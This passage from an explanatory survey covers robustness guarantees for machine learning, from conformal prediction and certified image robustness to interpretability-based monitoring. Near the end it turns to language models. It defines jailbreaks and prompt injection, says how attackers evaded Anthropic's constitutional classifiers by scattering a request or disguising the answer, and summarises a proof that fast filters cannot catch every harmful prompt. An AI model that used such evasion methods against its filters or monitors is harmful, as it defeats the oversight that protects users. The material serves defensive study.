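The guarantee has a two-line proof. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. When it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives

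$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\,(0.1\,T-\text{number of misses}).$$

If $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, the left side can't exceed 0.905 in size, so the share of misses is within $0.905/(0.005\,T)=181/T$ of 0.1. After 1,000 predictions the gap could still be as large as 18 percentage points, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point takes 18,100 predictions.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, predicting each day's squared return. With a fixed threshold, the intervals for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted intervals remained reliable. The adjusted threshold did well on all 12 stocks they tested, though they plotted only four, chosen because the fixed threshold clearly failed on them. In a second test, they predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote total in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. With the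 fixed threshold, coverage dropped whenever a new time zone began to report, but with the adjusted one it stayed close to 90 percent.

A large step size follows changes quickly but makes the size of the prediction sets fluctuate. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift as it changes, so users don't have to know it in advance.

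The proof makes no assumption about the inputs, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses all of them. But it covers only the long-run average. Repeatedly giving nine sets that contain every possible answer and then an empty set also achieves 90 percent coverage. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are attacks that succeed unless the set contains every possible answer. These attacks can use up all the misses that a 90 percent target allows, and the method then makes the sets for ordinary inputs so large that they almost never miss. An attacker can therefore make the predictions useless without raising the long-run error rate.

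Feedback is also often slow or missing. A stock's return is known the next day, while a fraudulent face check may go undetected for months or forever. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed feedback as an open problem.

### Allowing for small adversarial changes

Developers can guard against attackers limited to small input changes by making the lists longer in advance. Asaf Gendler and co-authors showed in 2022 that such changes break the usual guarantee, as *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports.

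If the score has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can raise it by at most $L\varepsilon$. The classifier therefore lists every label with a score of at most $q+L\varepsilon$. If the correct label scored at most $q$ on the original image, it is still listed after the attack, so coverage remains at least 90 percent.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied this to ImageNet with a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 0.02, the lists contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average. Their coverage was 97.4 percent, above the target, because the method allows for an attack on every image. A competing method based on randomized smoothing listed all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Lipschitz method. The protection is still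 slight, because a radius of 0.02 is equivalent to changing a single brightness value by about 5 of 255 levels.

A shorter average length does not always make a method more useful, however. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that a method giving one label for half the images and every label for the rest would be more useful than one that always gives 100 labels, although the first method's average is five times higher.

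Developers who want small prediction sets can leave them unchanged and calculate how far coverage could fall under attack. Massena and colleagues derived bounds on this drop that hold for attacks of every size at once. They also found that earlier bounds by two other groups were invalid because of a mistake resembling overfitting. Their correction uses an additional held-out set, separate from the calibration images.

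Smoothing has since become much cheaper. Zargarbashi and colleagues add random noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image. The noisy images are still exchangeable, so the ordinary proof applies to them. If an attacker moves the new image by at most $r$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, coverage can fall from $\beta$ to no less than

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

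the same expression that limits the loss of votes in randomized smoothing. Some images have higher coverage than others, but the formula still holds for the average because it is a convex function of $\beta$. For $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a coverage of 90 percent could fall to 78 percent. To keep 90 percent under attack, the developer calibrates for 96.3 percent, which means taking the 963rd smallest of 999 scores instead of the 900th.

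The lists are about as long as those from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), which needs around 100 noisy copies of each image. With a large network, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under 3 minutes, compared with nearly 6 hours for 128 copies. However, the list for an image varies more with the noise. The noise must be new for each query, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

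### Cheaper certificates with an average guarantee

The same idea can reduce the computation needed to certify a single answer, which takes thousands of runs of the network with standard smoothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of those runs with a quick check. The system adds noise to the image once and approves the answer if the network's confidence is above a threshold. The resulting guarantee holds only on average.

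To set the threshold, the developer runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and sees which ones fail. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false approvals, on average, to at most 5 percent of all inputs. A false approval occurs when the check approves an answer that an attack has changed.

| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Answers certified | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
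| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Quick check alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Quick check, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Each row includes fifty runs used to choose the answer by vote, so the quick check itself takes only one run. The combined method certifies more answers than the full certificate because it includes some false approvals. The check rejects far more answers at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it approves 29 percent of answers, compared with 55 percent for the full certificate.

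The 5 percent limit is a share of all inputs, not just approved ones. Since the check approves only 56 percent of inputs, up to 9 percent of approved answers could be wrong in this way. In the experiment, false approvals made up 2.3 percent of all inputs. The guarantee also requires the original images to come from the same source as the calibration images, so it covers an attacker who alters an image within the radius but not one who chooses which image to start from. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the risk can exceed 5 percent for particular classes. They suggest the method for jobs such as auditing large datasets, where a limited number of mistakes is acceptable.

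### Bounds for every nearby distribution

All these repairs rely on knowing the kind of change or on getting feedback. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, instead limit only how far the new distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$. They measure this with the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\left(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\right)^2dz},$$

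where $p$ and $q$ are the densities and $z$ is an input with its label. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

Their proof treats the square roots of the densities as vectors of length 1. If the distance is $\rho$, the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors satisfies $\cos\theta=1-\rho^2$. A model with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on $P$ has its own angle $\varphi$, given by $\sin^2\varphi=\epsilon$, which measures how far $P$ is from distributions on which the model makes no mistakes. Moving to $Q$ can increase that angle by at most $\theta$, so the error rate on $Q$ is at most

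$$\sin^2(\varphi+\theta),$$

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. The bound requires nothing of the model, and Weber and colleagues computed it for large ImageNet networks. It also applies to prediction sets with a fixed threshold, counting each miss as an error. Calculating backwards gives the coverage a developer would need on $P$ to be sure of 90 percent on $Q$.

| Hellinger distance | Highest possible error if it is 10% on the training distribution | Coverage needed there to keep 90% |
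|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 46% | not possible below 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | not possible below 100% |

The bounds grow quickly because they cover every distribution within the distance, including very unfavourable ones. If a tenth of the inputs are attacks unlike anything in training, the distance is 0.23 and the bound is 36 percent, although the error rate can't exceed 19 percent. Another distribution at the same distance reaches 36 percent with no unfamiliar inputs, because the inputs that the model already gets wrong become 3.6 times as common. An attacker who keeps resending inputs the model is known to get wrong produces this kind of shift.

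Weber and colleagues checked the bounds on 100,000 random changes in how common each class was, using photographs and restaurant reviews. The measured errors stayed within the bounds, usually by a wide margin. The bounds were much closer to the measured errors in a test with coloured digits. The classifier in that test had learned to rely on colour, and the researchers swapped the colours in a growing share of the images.

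To use these guarantees, the developer needs a value for the distance. If only the class frequencies change, the developer can calculate it from the old and new frequencies. If the images themselves change, the developer would have to estimate it from samples, which Weber and colleagues describe as largely an open problem, or else assume a value. Assuming 0.1 may be reasonable for the same hospital a year later, but an attacker can push this distance, like the total variation distance, to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

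## Using a network's internals to explain, prove and monitor its behaviour

The bounds for nearby distributions treat a model as a black box, which is one reason they are so loose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study a trained network's parameters and activations (the numbers its layers produce for a given input) to try to work out how it computes its answers. This work has helped explain why networks are fragile, shortened some proofs about them, and led to tools that monitor networks in use.

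### Training on labels that look wrong

A tiny change to a photo of a dog can make a network answer "ship". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such changes, which look like noise, often have a meaning that people can't see.

They call any number computed from an image a feature. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and features scaled to have mean 0, a feature $f$ helps classification if

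$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,$$

and it still helps under attack if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, a faint texture might average 0.3 in the first formula, but if an attacker can shift its value by 1, the second formula gives −0.7. Ordinary training still uses the texture because it improves accuracy.

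To find out how much such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a strange training set:

1. Take each training image from CIFAR-10 and pick a new class for it at random.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigns the image to the new class.
3. Give the altered image the new class as its label, so that a person sees a dog labelled "ship".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on normal images with correct labels.

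The new network got 63.3 percent right. If the changes were noise, it should have got about 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. In a second version, the new class depended on the old one. For example, every dog was relabelled "ship". The new network still got 43.7 percent right, whereas a network that learned from what people see would have called every dog in the test a ship and scored close to zero. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9 and 64.4 percent, compared with 96.6 percent after normal training.

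The second version is stronger evidence than the first. In the first, the labels can keep a little of their original meaning, because changing an image towards "ship" may add something faintly ship-like that a person could also recognise. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it explains only a small part of the accuracy.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added a variation first tried by Preetum Nakkiran. They searched for image changes that fool one network but not copies trained from different random seeds. Networks trained on the altered images learned nothing useful.

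| Training images (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues | Accuracy, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Altered to fool one network only, random | – | 11.3% |
| Altered to fool one network only, fixed | – | 7.8% |

Some adversarial inputs therefore exploit real patterns in the data, while others exploit quirks of a single network. Crawford and colleagues call the second kind bugs. Bugs are easy to disturb. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or colour change, the attacked network classified 86 percent of them correctly, while 95 percent of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's class. Bugs also matter mainly for weak attacks. When each brightness value could change by up to 3 levels, about 40 percent of the successful attacks on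 an ordinary network barely affected the other copies, compared with only 0.2 percent at 8 levels.

More data from the same source won't stop a network from using non-robust features, because they do predict the label in that data. They are also hard to remove. Ilyas and colleagues built images that mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. In the replication, a network trained this way got 42.2 percent right under attacks of 3 levels, compared with 3.7 percent for a normally trained one. At 8 levels it got 2.0 percent, while an adversarially trained network got 61.6 percent. Crawford and colleagues found that the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

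### Features that share directions

A second account looks at how networks store features. Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. Reading feature $j$ from the activations $h$ then gives

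$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive at any one time. But suppose feature $j$ overlaps by 0.1 with each of 1,000 others, and an attacker moves each of those by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum. The reading rises by $1{,}000\times0.01\times0.1=1$, although the Euclidean norm of the change is only 0.32.

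Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks that stored more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number they stored.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) went further in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by predicting the attacks themselves. For a simple linear network, they calculated from the overlaps which change to the input would do the most damage. Projected gradient descent, which doesn't use this calculation, found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks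 failed.

Their result also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Attacks transferred between copies of a network only 5 percent of the time when the training data allowed many arrangements of features, but 98 percent of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every copy.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the overlaps between classes with how successful attacks also changed the scores of the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had 10, and attacks still succeeded with 10. Overlap in earlier layers may explain some of these successes, but the experiment doesn't show that. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to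 make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

The features of most real networks are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition.

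But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They measured each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation in an autoencoder and estimated the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i},$$

which equals the number of features if all of them are used equally. When small networks had only two classes to tell apart, adversarial training up to doubled this number. With ten classes, it fell by as much as 60 percent. In the deep layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it rose up to fourfold. Networks with capacity to spare seem to add features when they become robust, while overstretched ones drop some. This might explain the different result on ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10. It counts against the simple claim that robustness requires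 less superposition, though the measure depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two accounts. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which Elimadi had labelled non-robust in advance. The design made this result likely, because the attacks could move an input by a distance of about 1 and no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so an attack could overwhelm any of them.

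The accounts are compatible, since one concerns which patterns are in the data and the other how a network stores them. The first has better evidence from full-sized image classifiers. Nobody has yet found a way to change superposition directly throughout such a network and test whether that makes it more robust.

### How a known mechanism shortens a proof

Neither account gives a guarantee for a particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of a network's mechanism to prove how accurate the network is over its entire input range. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$ such lists, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. Doing so gave an average accuracy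 of 99.92 percent, but each additional number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

Each transformer's single attention layer takes a weighted average over the four positions, giving much more weight to larger numbers, and copies the number with the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number 10 below the largest gets roughly 1/230,000 as much weight.

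Knowing that the layer computes a weighted average is already enough to shorten the proof. Take the list 50, 20, 35, 10. The network is right if every wrong answer scores lower than 50. If small effects of position are ignored, the lead of a given wrong answer over 50 has the form

$$\frac{N+n_{20}+n_{35}}{D+d_{20}+d_{35}}.$$

Here $d_{20}$ and $d_{35}$ are the weights of the two middle numbers, $n_{20}$ and $n_{35}$ are those weights times each number's effect on the lead, and $N$ and $D$ come from the 50 and the 10. Now replace both middle numbers with 20, and then both with 35:

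$$\frac{N+2n_{20}}{D+2d_{20}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{N+2n_{35}}{D+2d_{35}}.$$

The numerator of the original fraction is the average of the other two numerators, and its denominator is the average of the other two denominators, so its value must lie between theirs. If the wrong answer scores lower than the correct answer on both simpler lists, it also scores lower on the original list, which doesn't need to be checked separately.

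The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the program assumes the worst order for each, about 179,000 cases remain instead of 16.8 million. The program can also reuse most of the computation from one case to the next.

Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Numbers far below the largest get hardly any weight, so a program can check one worst case that covers them all instead of trying each one.

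| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Finding each part's worst value separately is too pessimistic when the parts depend on the same number, as interval propagation was for the toy network with two ReLUs. Moving the predictable share of one part into the other before searching reduces this error, and here it doubled the accuracy the program could prove.

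These bounds are averages over all lists. At 95.3 percent, the network could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 lists, and an attacker could look for them. But the program records which cases it has proved, so a system could answer only those and abstain on the rest.

### Errors that add up

The main obstacle is that no explanation covers everything in a network. Gross and colleagues found that one pattern in the matrix that sets the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have.

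This becomes a serious problem when errors from several parts combine. If 10,000 errors of size 0.001 have unrelated signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't constrain the signs must allow for a total of 10. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, each of which also has one dominant pattern. Simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the worst combination of leftovers gave a bound on the total error that was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

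A better bound on the leftovers can greatly raise the accuracy a proof guarantees. In one proof that simplified a different part of the network, a standard method guaranteed only 0.0003 percent accuracy, while a bound better suited to the problem guaranteed 63.3 percent with about the same number of operations. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability won't solve the problem. They suggest accepting arguments about what typically happens instead of strict worst-case guarantees, but such arguments would be a weaker defence against someone who searches for exceptions.

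### Extensions since 2024

The first proofs covered a single attention layer and nothing else. Transformers normally also contain layers of simple nonlinear units, which in some models are ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a layer of ReLUs in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For remainders after division by 113, one such network computes, for each possible answer $c$, a sum of terms of the form

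$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, and for wrong answers the terms partly cancel. Earlier work had found this method but couldn't say how the ReLUs carry out their part. The 2024 study shows that they approximate an integral by a sum, and it backs this up with a formal proof.

Later studies have tried larger models but proved narrower statements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses solver-based verification, like that used on the collision-avoidance network, to find a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. According to the overview *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the method guarantees that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous range of inputs, but both this method and compact proofs still work only on small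 models.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes the verification of a small circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The circuit has three connections and closes quotation marks, and it was verified over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. This required removing the model's normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. A guarantee for the altered model doesn't carry over to the original.

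### Watching for unusual activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors a network without needing a full explanation of how it works. Developers record the network's activations on inputs they trust and use them to model what is normal. When the network is in use, they flag any prediction whose activations don't fit that model. Suppose a face check normally relies on the area around the eyes, but accepts one photo mainly because of a pattern on a pair of glasses. The output is the usual "same person", but the activations may be unusual enough to flag. The feature-distance scores for unfamiliar images are a simple version of this method that uses only one layer.

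In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that used many kinds of activations and scoring rules on language models with deliberately odd behaviour. The detectors had to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in the training environment. Some separated the two kinds of input very well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task, so a developer can't assume that a detector will work on a new task. The researchers think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

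Gorton and Lewis ran 100,000 normal and attacked images through a ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder on each stage. Their results give an idea of false-alarm rates for a very simple monitor that counts active features. The table shows the average counts and, in brackets, an estimate of the share of attacks that the monitor would catch if it wrongly flagged 5 percent of normal images. The estimate is based on the spread of the counts and assumes they are roughly normally distributed.

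| Stage of the network | Normal images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 42 (43%) | 42 (36%) |
| 2 | 62 | 68 (5%) | 76 (55%) |
| 3 | 73 | 75 (4%) | 101 (94%) |
| 4 | 126 | 128 (5%) | 351 (nearly all) |

In the last stage, the count detects almost every many-step attack, but on one-step attacks it does no better than flagging images at random. A developer who tested only the stronger, many-step attack would greatly overestimate how well the count detects attacks. If attacks are rare, most of the alarms will be false, as with detectors of unfamiliar images.

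None of these attacks tried to keep the count low, but an attacker who knows about a monitor can optimise an input to fool both the model and the monitor.

### Checking whether an explanation is true

These methods depend on the explanations being right, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. Ilyas and colleagues point out that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. If such a network classifies dogs, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out some of the features it uses.

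Sparse autoencoders are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often judge a feature by whether a short description predicts when it is active, or by whether changing it alters the output as expected. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of these measures by Korznikov and co-authors, who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual measures, so a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Bereska and colleagues warn that autoencoders with different starting points may also give different feature counts for the same network.

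A proof is a much harder test to pass by accident. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that computes a worst-case bound, and everything the explanation leaves out counts against it. Among proofs of the same kind for the 151 transformers, the bounds were tightest for the models whose attention was closest to the single dominant pattern.

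Researchers can also use the method to decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn a generalised form of addition, such as combining two ways of rearranging five objects. The researchers turned both their own explanation and an earlier one into proofs. Their explanation gave better bounds with shorter proofs, and they argue that the earlier accounts did not fully explain the networks. However, a poor bound doesn't refute an explanation, because accumulated errors can ruin the bound even when the explanation is mostly right.

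For networks too large for a proof, researchers can test an explanation on inputs they did not use to find it. They predict what the network will do, or what will happen if they change one part of it, and then compare the prediction with the result. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) turns this comparison into formal conditions and applies them to the explanation of the network that adds with cosines.

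Such a test would have exposed an explanation that fits only a few examples, but it gives little evidence about inputs from another source. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies identified mechanisms from single inputs without proving that they persist when the input changes slightly. The paper's method certifies that a mechanism persists throughout a small neighbourhood of an input. The method works for individual mechanisms but has not yet been extended to circuits of several attention heads.

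## Chatbots and AI agents that read untrusted text

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent runs on one too, and can also take actions such as searching the web, editing files or sending email. Both accept any text as input, and most of the guarantees described so far carry over to them poorly.

An image certificate covers every change below a certain size. Text can't change by a tiny amount, because its units are whole tokens, and no known distance between texts tracks their meaning. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word but are opposite instructions, while "Settle the bill" means the same as "Pay the invoice" and shares only the word "the" with it. Researchers can certify some text classifiers against one-word edits, but an agent should not respond identically to "Pay the invoice"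 and "Don't pay the invoice". Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant from which to compute a radius. Checking the whole input range, as for the collision-avoidance network, is infeasible too, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of just 100 tokens.

It is also rarely clear what counts as a correct answer. Unlike the question of whether an email is spam, a request for a summary has many good answers. Nobody has a formula for identifying them, just as nobody has one for identifying pedestrians in a camera image. Researchers therefore study narrower goals, such as answering questions with known answers, refusing dangerous requests, or never sending a private file to a stranger.

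The attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce output that its developer has tried to prevent, such as help with building a weapon. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into a model's input so that the model follows them instead of the intended ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the injection direct if the user supplies the instructions and indirect if they arrive in outside material, such as a web page or an email. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an explanation that prompt injection works because AI systems can't distinguish the user's commands from malicious instructions hidden in the content they process.

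### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Chatbots sometimes fail on easy questions even when nobody is attacking them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Those in the same family require the same skill but differ in names, order or picture. Each model answered every question six times.

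The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If $c$ of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer among the six lowers this from 1 to $5/15$, or one third. The family's score is the product of these values for its four questions.

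| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on one try, but averaged 86 percent on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time, so it gets all 16 answers right more often than the $0.978^{16}=70$ percent expected if its errors were spread at random. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from answers that varied.

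When a model's answers to the same question vary, an attacker can repeat the question until the model gets it wrong. A question that one model always gets wrong may also work against many others. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failures.

These scores probably understate the models' reliability on typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one earlier model had failed. People answered 90.8 percent of the families' original questions correctly on one try, which is below the best models' scores. The study didn't test people on repeats or variants.

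Errors in reading pictures caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. In another 8 percent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a well-known puzzle and solved the original version.

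### Filters for dangerous requests

A developer who can't make a chatbot refuse every dangerous request can put filters around it. Anthropic's filters mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off. To train the classifiers, developers write a "constitution" that lists harmful and permitted kinds of content, and use it to generate many artificial examples. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and retrain.

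The original system refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and required 23 percent more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports two ways around it. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request across a long, harmless-looking prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which didn't receive the prompt, failed to detect the meaning. Such tricks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

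The successor judges each answer together with its prompt. It works in stages to save computing:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations at each token. This is a monitor of internal activations trained to recognise one kind of content.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
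3. The system adds 55 percent of the probe's raw score to 45 percent of the classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

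Training the probe is less simple. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange before it is complete. A harmful answer often starts with harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those would cause many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weight the training loss at token $t$ by

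$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

Passages that the probe already scores as harmless then have little effect, while a confident false alarm adds a large penalty. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. The two combined did much better than either, because they tend to make different mistakes.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most dangerous questions on a subject. Testers had eight target questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

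| Design | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Computing relative to the original design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported. The final system refuses one query in 2,000 (0.05 percent), and false refusals may be rarer than that, since some of the refused queries may be real attacks. The original system refused 0.38 percent, but much of the improvement seems to come from rebuilding the old design, which brought the rate down to 0.073 percent.

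The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the old design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. Nobody found a method that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one for the two-classifier design during the paid testing either, but experts outside the programme later broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools.

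### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise every harmful prompt. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

Their puzzle starts with two secret prime numbers $p$ and $q$, their product $n=pq$, and a random number $r$. The solution is

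$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

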